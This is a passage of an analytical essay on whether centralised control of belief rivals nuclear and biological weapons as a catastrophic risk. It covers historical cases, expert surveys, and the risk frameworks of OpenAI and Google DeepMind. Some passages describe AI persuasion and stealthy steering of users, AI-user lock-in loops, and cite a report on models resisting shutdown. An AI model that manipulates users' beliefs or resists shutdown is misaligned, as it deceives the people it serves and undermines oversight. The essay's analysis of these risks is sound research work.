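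China has avoided famine since 1961 without a free press. Meng and colleagues suggest this is because the state took less grain, imported more and abandoned its most extreme policies. Censorship can delay the correction of a policy that causes famine, but it does not cause famine on its own.

During the Great Leap Forward famine, China's peasants knew they were starving. The false beliefs that mattered most were held by the people who could send grain, so a catastrophe of this kind can happen without the population being deceived. Deceiving the population was useful to the government afterwards, when it played down the number of deaths and ran campaigns blaming bad weather and corrupt officials.

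### Failure to respond to an emergency

In many emergencies, the public needs to know the truth as well as officials, because both have to act. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, the authorities waited about 36 hours before evacuating the nearest town. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear power station detected the radiation. Many children nearby went on drinking milk contaminated with radioactive iodine, which contributed to thousands of cases of thyroid cancer.

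Recent research has concentrated on emergencies in which people hear too many false reports. In September 2025 the British think tank Demos and the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) asked 30 experts to work through four invented crises. Seger describes one of them, a run on Britain's banks, in most detail:

1. Hostile states gradually undermine confidence in the banks with reports that are exaggerated but plausible.
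2. Small thefts from bank accounts come to light. The thefts are real, but people come to see them as evidence of a cover-up and stop believing official reassurances.
3. Panic spreads through social media and messaging apps, helped by deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations) of trusted financial figures.
4. So many people try to move their money that digital banking starts to fail.
5. One bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, and the public takes this as proof that the banks are collapsing.

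A panic can make a false rumour that a bank is failing come true. Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers with £1,000 each, keeps £100,000 in cash and has lent out the rest. If 100 customers believe the rumour and withdraw everything, the cash is gone. The other 900 then have good reason to demand their money too, even if they never believed the rumour. Deposit insurance and emergency loans from the central bank exist to prevent this, but they calm only customers who trust the promises behind them. Seger notes that only 43 percent of Britons consider the government trustworthy.

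In another scenario, deepfakes make a minority appear responsible for a far-right chemical attack and provoke revenge. In a third, corrupted records and unverifiable evidence cause the legal system to break down. In the fourth, which is the closest to centralised control, a foreign technology superpower uses its hold over digital infrastructure to cripple essential services.

Most steps in the banking scenario have some precedent, such as the rumours about Metro Bank, but no country has gone through the whole sequence. If each of the five steps had a 50 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five happening would be about 3 percent.

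People can also die because they disbelieve a true warning. In *Exploring epistemic security*, Seger imagines receiving a text message about a likely nuclear strike without being able to tell whether it is fake. Argentines were right to distrust their government's inflation figures, but people who have learned to distrust their government may also ignore an evacuation order. A controller can therefore leave a society less able to handle emergencies even after losing control of what its people believe.

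### Escalation to war

False claims have already helped to start wars. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, citing weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. In a *Washington Post* poll a few months later, about seven in ten Americans said Saddam Hussein had probably been personally involved in the attacks of 11 September 2001, though there was no good evidence that he had. The United States had many independent newspapers, but they relied heavily on the same officials and exiles for information about Iraq's weapons, so they tended to make the same errors.

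In October 2022, a false claim became part of a nuclear crisis. Ukraine's advancing army threatened to trap about 25,000 Russian troops on the west bank of the Dnipro river. On 23 October, Russian state media reported that Ukraine had almost finished a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, and would blame Russia for the explosion. There was never any evidence for this, according to a summary of *Russia’s “dirty bomb” disinformation, annotated*, from the magazine Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

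*Six Days in October*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, follows the crisis day by day. Russia's defence minister phoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts on 23 October. The next day, a Russian commander said his forces were preparing to operate in a radioactive environment. On 26 October President Putin repeated the claim and oversaw an annual exercise that simulated a massive nuclear strike. A day later he said that Russia had no reason to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and after 28 October the warnings stopped. By 9 November the Russian troops had escaped across the river.

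The American, British and French governments rejected the claim at once and feared that Russia was inventing an excuse to use a nuclear weapon. That autumn, American intelligence put the likelihood of Russian nuclear use at "fifty percent or higher", according to *What We Know And What We Don't Know About The Fall Crisis* (Kühn, 2026).

Experts still disagree about why Russia made the claim. Polina Sinovets argues that Putin wanted to justify a possible nuclear strike in advance and intimidate Ukraine and its allies while his troops withdrew (Drollette, 2026, *Introduction*). CSIS lists five possible motives and considers a veiled threat one of the weaker ones, because Russia made no clear demands and American officials saw no unusual movements of its nuclear forces. It finds more support for the possibilities that Russia was preparing to use a nuclear weapon or that its leaders believed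 the story because of bad intelligence. If they did believe it, they were misled by the reports they received, as China's leaders were in 1959.

The danger in this crisis came from Western governments' uncertainty about what Russia intended, not from mass false belief, since those governments never believed the allegation. The United States responded almost entirely with public statements and private diplomacy. It avoided military moves that Russia might have misread, and it encouraged India and China to oppose nuclear use publicly. Kühn (2025), in *The Fall Crisis of 2022*, finds that deterrence and the taboo against nuclear weapons stand out among the explanations for Russia's restraint, but that no verifiable evidence settles the question.

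Russia has since made similar claims. In February 2026 one of its intelligence services accused France and Britain of considering giving Ukraine nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims* (2026). All three countries denied it.

Herbert Lin has written three hypothetical scenarios in which AI worsens a nuclear crisis. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), they involve Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe. In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, Lin argues that language models let many more people produce convincing false material, because using them takes little expertise. Such material could contaminate intelligence, make one country misread another's signals, and give analysts more than they can check.

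Mass false belief could also leave leaders less time to decide. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted 13 days, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) quotes Robert F. Kennedy's view that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Lin's scenarios remain conjecture. Governments can compare a suspicious video with satellite images or telephone the other side, if they have time and believe what they hear.

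### Entrenchment

Mass false belief could lead to catastrophe through *entrenchment*, a state of affairs that removes the means of correcting it and so may last indefinitely. People who survive a famine or a war can find out what went wrong and try to prevent another, but a regime that controlled belief completely could keep its subjects from ever learning that it had made a mistake.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls this danger "unrecoverable dystopia". He counts it as an existential risk, one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, even if nobody dies. Some dystopias might last because a small group enforces them. Others might last although almost nobody wants them, because people can't coordinate to end them. Preference falsification, in which people hide their real opinions, could prevent that coordination. Control over belief could also produce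 a dystopia that most of its inhabitants sincerely want and so would have no reason to resist.

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) considers whether AI could cause a disaster through persuasion alone, without being as capable as humans or having goals of its own. He expects AI to become more persuasive gradually while people's defences also improve, resulting in a decline in society's collective ability to work out what is true, "but not a massive one". He wrote this as speculation two years before ChatGPT. The eight-week test of stealth persuasion somewhat supports his moderate view, although it is weak evidence about the effects of decades of exposure.

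A false belief might also become entrenched without anyone intending it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a loop in which an AI system learns from its users, who then treat its answers as independent confirmation of what they already thought. In their model, one AI system talks to N − 1 people, who all keep making new observations of the truth. The AI system gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI system's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as trustworthy as one's own. The group is certain to end up with a false belief if

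(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and weights of 0.12, the left side is 1.44. Each time a belief passes from the people to the AI system and back, its weight is multiplied by 1.44, so after ten round trips it has about 38 times its original weight. New observations arrive only at a steady rate, so they can't outweigh the errors people happened to make at the start. People become so confident that new evidence hardly affects them, whereas in the averaging models direct observation kept pulling them towards the truth.

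The result depends heavily on how the AI system combines its users' beliefs. If the weights it gave them added up to 1, lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI system more than they trusted themselves. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking works against the loop.

They also simulated the loop with 100 language-model "people", who consulted a supposed expert that only summarised their own opinions. On four topics from an online debating forum, the group's opinions converged near one extreme. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence about the topics.

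The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages across about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models through another website. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. By the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed downwards, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers are not certain what caused the drops. People may write about fewer ideas without believing anything false.

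### Would the old causes of collapse still work?

Regimes of this kind have not lasted, and Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, asks whether this was inevitable or lucky. In a passage from the chapter quoted by Econlib (2005), he points out that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" survived less than 13 years, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao died. Caplan thinks that if such regimes are bound to be short-lived, they probably don't count as a global catastrophic risk, but that if future dictators could learn from their predecessors' mistakes, the risk would be among the most important. He guessed there was a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand.

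Caplan thinks that how long such a regime lasts depends mainly on succession. A dictator needs human supporters, and the next leader may not share the last one's beliefs. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could remove both problems. Automated soldiers and officials might obey orders that human ones would refuse, and a regime could keep replacing them with copies of one perfectly loyal model. But the regime would first have to make advanced AI reliably loyal, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that there is no agreed way to align and control such systems. A model that never changed would also become outdated, and retraining it might change its loyalties.

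Economic failure is hard for any regime to hide, as Hungary's government discovered in 2026, but it brings down a regime only if people can act on it. North Korea's famine in the 1990s killed 2 to 3 million people by common estimates, about a tenth of the population, although Meng and colleagues caution that reliable accounts are scarce. The ruling family survived it and has twice passed power from father to son. At 78 years old, the North Korean state has lasted longer than the Soviet Union did, even though it borders a much richer and freer country. This is good evidence that such a regime can survive succession, economic failure and the example of a freer neighbour. However, North Korea has depended on foreign aid and Chinese support, and a world government would have no outside support.

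The example of other countries shows people that another way of life is possible. Caplan thinks this matters especially for future leaders, who may lose faith in the system when they see how people live elsewhere. The effect on the public is less certain. In "Opium for the Masses" (2009), the political scientists Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that East Germans who could watch West German television were more satisfied with their government than those who could not, apparently because the programmes entertained them.

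Under a world government, people would have no other country to compare with their own. A regime confined to one country would still have neighbours that could take in its exiles and publish what it hid, as when Sweden's radiation monitors exposed the Chernobyl accident. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a world government might arise if AI made one country far more powerful than all the others, or if the major powers agreed to govern dangerous technology together. Without rival states, its constitution could last for an extremely long time. Caplan warns that people who want a world government to prevent other catastrophes could help bring about this one (Econlib, 2008).

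## Is the danger comparable to that of weapons?

Many writers accept that false information makes nuclear war and climate change harder to prevent. The security scholar Herbert Lin went further in a 2019 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and called "cyber-enabled information warfare" an existential threat "in its own right". He warned of a "global information dystopia" in which logic, truth and reality would no longer support democratic government. Stanford University's summary of the article, *The Existential Threat From Cyber-enabled Information Warfare*, calls this a "realistic possibility". GZERO Media's *The Fake News Atom Bomb*, a commentary on the article, calls the claim "startling".

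Lin wrote about hostile campaigns that leave people unable to agree on what is true, which is closer to fragmentation than to centralised control. There is a stronger case that centralised control is as dangerous as weapons, because a worldwide regime that controlled belief might last indefinitely, whereas the survivors of a nuclear war could try to prevent another.

### What parity could mean

The claim that centralised control of belief is as dangerous as weapons could mean that such control is as deadly, as likely to end in permanent loss, or as important to prevent. The claim can be false in one of these senses and true in another.

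It is hard to defend the claim that centralised control over belief could kill as many people as weapons could. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in the journal *Nature Food* (2022) that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion people, because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests. False belief has no known way to kill on that scale except by helping to cause a war or a pandemic.

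Historical death tolls give a less clear comparison. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed roughly 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed at least 16.5 million. If false harvest reports caused even a tenth of those deaths, they caused more deaths than nuclear weapons have. But nobody has measured the share, and the reports misled the government more than the public.

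The danger can also be judged by whether the loss would be permanent. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. His figure for nuclear war is low because he thinks some people would probably survive and rebuild.

Even a small probability would therefore be enough to match nuclear weapons in this sense. Caplan guesses that there is a 5 percent chance of a lasting world totalitarian government within a thousand years, which is about 0.5 percent per century if the chance is the same in every century. That is five times Ord's figure for nuclear war and about a seventh of his figure for engineered pandemics. But both men's figures are guesses, and a totalitarian government could depend on force more than on control of belief.

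Even if control of belief is less likely than nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, preventing it could deserve more effort if the risk is easier to reduce. Suppose nuclear war carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and a certain budget would cut that risk by a hundredth, or 0.01 percentage points. If control of belief carries half the risk, but the same budget would cut it by a twentieth, the reduction would be 0.025 percentage points.

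### Weapons and control side by side

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Control of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to hours, then years of hunger | Days to months | Months to decades |
| Deaths so far | Roughly 110,000 to 210,000 | Uncertain, mostly from Japan's attacks on China before and during the Second World War | None directly; an unknown share of some famines, wars and massacres |
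| Possible deaths | Billions | Millions or more | No clear limit, but only through other disasters |
| Reversibility | Survivors could probably rebuild | Survivors could probably rebuild, but a disease may keep spreading | Reversible while critics can reach the public; perhaps permanent after that |
| Detectability | Nobody could miss an explosion | Doctors would notice an outbreak but might not know its origin | Low, because successful control hides the evidence |
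| What an attacker needs | Fissile material, special equipment and secret knowledge | A laboratory and trained staff | Power over most trusted sources |
| Defences | Deterrence, treaties and control of materials | Disease monitoring, vaccines and protective equipment | Independent sources, courts and elections |
| Quality of evidence | Two attacks, about 2,000 test explosions and well-understood physics | Natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and a few attacks | Historical cases and short experiments, but no example of permanent control |

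Control of belief seems to differ from a weapon most in how slowly it works. A slow danger gives people time to respond, but they may never realise that they must. Hungary's government spent 16 years building its media system and still lost an election, so slowness helped its opponents. But slowness would help a ruler who also used the time to take over the courts and the vote count.

An attacker's needs depend on whether the aim is to confuse people or to control them. Lin and Kerr (2017), in *On Cyber-Enabled Information Warfare and Information Operations*, describe how information warfare appeals to countries too weak to challenge the United States with conventional forces. Such campaigns are cheap and often anonymous, and they work at any distance. Lin and Kerr found some modest defences, but "no good solutions" for countering them on a large scale in free societies.

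These advantages belong to an attacker who wants to spread confusion. Someone who wants to control most of a country's trusted sources needs a great deal of money, legal power or a dominant product, and usually many accomplices. Controlling belief worldwide would be harder still. An attacker who can afford to spread falsehoods usually can't achieve complete control, so it would be a mistake to describe the threat as both inexpensive and permanent.

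By comparison, nuclear weapons are hard to get, but someone who has one needs little else to do damage with it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe dangers from its models, lists fissile material, specialised equipment and classified knowledge among the obstacles to building one. OpenAI is more worried about biological threats. The framework warns that a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions of people, and that society would have few safeguards against it.

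The evidence about weapons is also better than the evidence about control of belief. Engineers can calculate what a bomb would do to a city. Researchers studying control of belief have cases such as Peru and Argentina, where control ended, and persuasion experiments that lasted weeks at most. Poor evidence doesn't make the danger small, but it means that estimates can differ a hundredfold.

### Hazards and risk factors

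Ord distinguishes dangers that cause a catastrophe directly, such as an asteroid or an engineered pandemic, from *risk factors*, which make other catastrophes more likely or worse. His main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. He suggests looking for others among the things that strain humanity's ability to make good decisions, and centralised control over what people believe would strain it.

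Control over what people believe could contribute to a catastrophe by hiding a dangerous weapons programme. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. The false story killed few people, if any, but for 13 years it helped to hide an illegal biological weapons programme that could have killed far more.

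Ord compares a risk factor with a hazard by asking how much the total risk would fall if the factor disappeared. He guessed that existential risk over the next century would be about a tenth lower without the prospect of great-power war. He put the total risk at one in six, so the reduction would be more than 1 percentage point, which exceeds the risk he assigned to most individual hazards.

The same method works for captured information. Suppose, using invented figures, that all the hazards facing humanity add up to a 5 percent chance of catastrophe per century, and that captured information makes each of them a fifth more likely. The total would rise to 6 percent, so captured information would add as much risk as a separate hazard with a 1 percent chance of causing catastrophe, even though it destroys nothing by itself.

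More generally, for small risks,

added risk ≈ c × (r × s × H + e)

Here c is the chance that one actor captures most of the world's trusted sources, and H is the total risk from other hazards. s is the share of H that depends on what people believe, r is the proportion by which capture raises that share, and e is the chance that capture becomes permanent. The example above assumes that capture is certain (c = 1), that every hazard depends on belief (s = 1), and that capture never becomes permanent (e = 0).

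| One change to the invented example | Added risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.0 |
| Capture raises each hazard by a fiftieth instead of a fifth | 0.1 |
| Capture doubles each hazard | 5.0 |
| Other hazards total 1 percent instead of 5 | 0.2 |
| Only half of the total depends on what people believe | 0.5 |
| Capture has a 10 percent chance of happening | 0.1 |
| Capture also has a 2 percent chance of becoming permanent | 3.0 |

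The result ranges from 0.1 to 5 percentage points when only one assumption changes. If capture has a 10 percent chance, raises hazards by 2 percent and affects only half of the total, the added risk falls to 0.005 points, or 1 in 20,000. No evidence settles any of these values. In the last row of the table, most of the added risk comes from permanence, so the case for parity with weapons depends heavily on whether control could last.

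Capture might also make some hazards less likely. A government that controlled information could suppress instructions for making a pathogen, or calm a panic about a nuclear attack that never happened. The value of r should be net of any such benefits.

The same risk can easily be counted twice. If the original estimate of 5 percent already allowed for captured information, adding another point would be wrong. Without capture, the total would be 5/1.2, or about 4.2 percent, so capture already accounts for about 0.8 points of the 5. A nuclear war that started because leaders believed a false report could also be counted under both nuclear weapons and information.

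Two risk factors can overlap in the same way. Suppose centralised control of information and great-power rivalry each make every hazard a fifth more likely, and their effects multiply. Together they raise the total risk from 5 to 7.2 percent, an increase of 2.2 percentage points. Removing either one would lower the total to 6 percent, a reduction of 1.2 points. The two reductions add up to 2.4 points, more than the factors contribute together, because each reduction includes the effect of their interaction.

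In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales suggests that disinformation, cyberattacks, inequality and easier access to weapons could interact to do much more harm than the sum of their separate effects, possibly enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He also warns against counting the same harm twice when attributing it to different factors.

Bales aims only to show that this path is plausible enough to explore, and he deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong. He also assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world. His argument therefore supports treating false information as a risk factor but does not cover the kind of worldwide control that would be most likely to become permanent.

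### How experts rank the dangers

The most detailed recent comparison is a survey about dangers from AI, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 272 experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would do by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures against it. The survey had three rounds, and between rounds the experts saw each other's ratings and reasons and could change their answers.

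| Risk from AI | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

On these figures, the experts considered power centralisation nearly as dangerous as weapons and cyberattacks, and the ranges overlap so much that the order could be due to chance. The experts thought the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and 11 percent for power centralisation if governments and companies took practical and affordable precautions.

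None of the categories matches control of belief. "Power centralisation" covers wealth and resources as well as influence. "False information" covers only errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, not deliberate deception. "Dangerous capabilities", which had the highest chance of catastrophe (21.5 percent), includes persuasion, but also weapons development and AI systems that copy themselves.

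Each expert also named the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5 percent, disinformation and influence at 22.1 percent, and the loss of a shared reality at 21.6 percent. Concern about public knowledge was therefore widespread, but split between deliberate deception and fragmentation.

The study's definition of "catastrophe" also covers very different outcomes: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, but few people would compare it to a nuclear war. On the other hand, Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than 1 million. The study therefore can't show that weapons and power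 centralisation would be equally deadly.

The percentages may be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but those are for a much worse catastrophe, one that kills at least 800 million people. The study also compares weapons with other dangers only where AI is involved, so its findings have little bearing on existing nuclear arsenals.

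The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, based on its annual survey of about 1,300 experts, ranked misinformation and disinformation second among risks for the next two years. Economic confrontation between countries ranked first, and armed conflict between states ranked fifth. A frequent, moderate harm can outrank a rare, enormous one over so short a period, so the ranking is poor evidence about existential risk.

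The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which published Lin's article, has been more cautious in its own statements. Each year it sets the Doomsday Clock, which symbolises how close humanity is to destroying itself. Lin contributed to the January 2019 report, which set the clock at two minutes to midnight, according to Air Force Times (2019). The 2025 statement called the spread of false information "a potent threat multiplier", which makes it a risk factor rather than a separate hazard. In January 2026 the Bulletin moved the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, but a single setting doesn't show how much each danger contributed.

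### What AI developers count as severe

AI companies have to decide whether persuasion belongs on the same list of dangers as biological weapons, and in 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite choices. OpenAI had included persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Its top danger level was a model that could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their own interest (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2025, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). The AI systems in published experiments are far less persuasive than that.

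In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The new version covers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To receive the closest monitoring, a risk must meet five criteria:

1. There is a plausible way for AI to cause the harm.
2. Tests can measure the ability that would cause it.
3. The harm would be severe.
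4. People could not already do the same thing with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly repair it.

OpenAI said persuasion did not meet the criteria but did not say which ones it failed. It added that many of the problems required action by society as a whole. OpenAI planned to handle persuasion through other policies, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

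Persuasion probably fails the fourth criterion most clearly, since governments deceived whole populations long before 2021, although AI may make it cheaper. The third and fifth are harder to judge. Changing a few votes is neither severe nor permanent by OpenAI's definition, but the harm from an entrenched regime would be irreparable almost by definition. The decision therefore makes sense for ordinary political persuasion but much less sense for the worst case.

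Fortune (2025) reported that some AI safety experts praised the new framework's clearer categories, while others had concerns. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, found the argument for dropping persuasion unconvincing. He agreed that society must respond to many of the problems but did not think this excused OpenAI from responding too. He also objected that persuasion had not even become a "research category", the framework's lower tier for dangers that need more study. OpenAI did move nuclear weapons to that tier, because nobody can study them fully without secret information.

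Persuasion has since returned to OpenAI's policies as "harmful manipulation". The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists it alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the same four categories in a sample framework for developers.

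OpenAI lists manipulation with three other dangers but treats it differently. It estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from the other three but not from manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring a model after release may work better against manipulation than testing it beforehand. This document also sets a lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

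OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains its main guide to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the highest level of danger for cyberattacks. On 1 September OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds, and its *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the highest level.

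Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list of severe risks in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind had developed new tests with human participants. A later Google DeepMind study (2026) randomly assigned people to groups and measured changes in their attitudes and behaviour. It also examined how often models try to manipulate people and how well they succeed.

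The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls its threshold for manipulation exploratory. A model would reach this threshold if it could change beliefs and behaviour in important situations systematically enough that severe harm would probably follow. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed a new model under the framework.

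Google DeepMind recommends the same level of protection against theft for models that reach its thresholds for manipulation, for cyberattacks, and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It argues against more expensive protection for manipulation because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself, whereas it stresses that defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. It also has a lower warning level, covering significant but not severe harm, for these weapons but not for manipulation.

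OpenAI's preference for monitoring is also an argument against relying on a threshold like Google DeepMind's. A test before release can measure whether a model changes people's opinions in one conversation, but the damage would depend on how many people used the model, what other sources they had and how long the steering continued. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, considers the new version of the framework an improvement overall, but finds the governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

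The company that owns an assistant is one of the actors best placed to steer its users. Google DeepMind defines misuse in terms of hostile actors who use or steal its models. It says that background checks and access limits are enough to handle misuse by its own staff. xAI blamed the changes to Grok's political instructions in February and May 2025 on people acting without approval. Neither change required an especially persuasive model. Protection against theft would not stop a company's own leaders from steering its assistant.

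## Do many independent sources protect a society?

Many sources can protect a society when one is captured, but only if they make different mistakes and people hear from more than one of them. A country can have hundreds of outlets and still lack this protection. Some writers think a single accurate source, perhaps an AI assistant, would serve the public better than many that disagree.

### How rivals expose a captured source

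Suppose a government is hiding a scandal, and each independent newspaper has a 20 percent chance of uncovering it. The public has a 67 percent chance of finding out if there are five newspapers, and an 89 percent chance if there are ten. If all ten take their political news from the same agency, the chance is 20 percent, the same as with one newspaper. Separate owners also make silence more expensive for the government to buy, as Besley and Prat's model of bribery showed.

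Other sources can contradict a captured one only if they have their own evidence, as Cavallo did when he exposed Argentina's falsified inflation index. A second office using the statistics institute's figures would have reached the same false result.

The statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula that shows how much a group of sources loses when their errors overlap. If k sources have errors with an average correlation of ρ, then

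effective number of independent sources = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0 between sources' errors means that one source's mistake makes another's no more or less likely, and a correlation of 1 means that they always go wrong together. Nine sources with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about three and a half independent ones. Adding more sources of the same kind can never raise that number above five, which is 1 divided by the correlation. One source with a new method can therefore add more than dozens that repeat the old one.

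### When less communication helps

Sources can also lose their independence by listening to each other too much. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated this in "The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities" (2007), with scientists who choose between two treatments. They know that treatment A works half the time, but not that treatment B is slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever treatment seems better, then updates that belief using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from.

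According to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018), such a simulation ends when the scientists either become nearly certain that B is better or all give up on B. If they give up, they stop collecting evidence about B and never discover their mistake.

Suppose treatment B works for 60 percent of patients. Ten doctors are each 65 percent confident that the rate is 60 percent rather than 40 percent, and each tries B on one patient. If the doctors share all their results, they will all give up on B when four or fewer patients improve, and the chance of that is 17 percent. Now suppose the doctors form a ring, and each sees only their own result and those of their two neighbours. A doctor then gives up only if all three patients fail to improve, so all ten doctors give up only if all ten patients fail to improve. The chance of that is about 1 in 10,000.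 Bad luck can still mislead the doctors in later rounds, and a ring takes longer to reach agreement, but somebody will probably still be testing B after a poor start.

In "The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity" (2010), Zollman gave stomach ulcers as a real example. Some early researchers suspected that bacteria caused them, but most dropped the idea after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. If fewer researchers had heard about the 1954 study, more might have kept looking for bacteria. Zollman also found that stubborn scientists can preserve variety in the same way, but that a community both stubborn and poorly connected may take far too long to agree.

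Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed in "In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?" (2017) that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, with few scientists, small samples and treatments that are almost equally good. If each of the ten doctors treated ten patients instead of one, the chance that full sharing would make them all give up after the first round would fall from 17 percent to under 2 percent. With 100 patients each, it would be practically zero, and limiting communication would only slow them down.

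Variety also does little good if people don't learn from those who disagree with them. James Weatherall and Cailin O'Connor found in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) that a community is generally less likely to reach the truth when its members want to act like their colleagues. In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), they modelled scientists who are all trying to find the better of two treatments, but who give less weight to evidence from colleagues with different beliefs. Such a community can still split permanently into two camps.

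The kind of information people share with each other also matters. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulated a dispute between the oxygen theory of burning and the older theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. Eight agents observed how much gas a burning material took up, and eight observed the change in its mass, which was a better test of the theories. When the groups told each other only what they expected to observe under each theory, those watching the gas favoured phlogiston and those watching the mass favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

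### Misleading people with true results

In December 1953, the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to use science of their own to counter the evidence that smoking causes cancer. The next year, their research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking. Much of this campaign relied on genuine findings by independent scientists.

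Weatherall and colleagues added such a campaign to Zollman's model. Policymakers hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every result but passes on only those that make B look worse than A. Nobody invents data, and the propagandist does not influence the scientists.

Suppose ten scientists each try B on ten patients in every round. In a typical round, the numbers of successes might be 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 6, 6, 5, 5 and 4. B worked for 60 of the 100 patients, but the propagandist reports only the lowest result, from a real study in which B worked for 4 of 10.

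Each scientist's results average 2 more successes than failures per round, but the results the propagandist picks out average 4.7 more failures than successes.

| Scientists a policymaker listens to | Average successes minus failures heard per round | Where belief ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.7 | B is worse (false) |
| 2 | −0.7 | B is worse (false) |
| 3 | +1.3 | B is better (true) |
| 10 | +15.3 | B is better (true) |

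Having more scientists doesn't solve the problem, because it also gives the propagandist more results that are misleading by chance to choose from. With 50 scientists, a policymaker would have to listen to 12 of them. Larger studies would help much more. If each scientist treated 100 patients per round, misleading results would be so rare that listening to one of the 50 would be enough.

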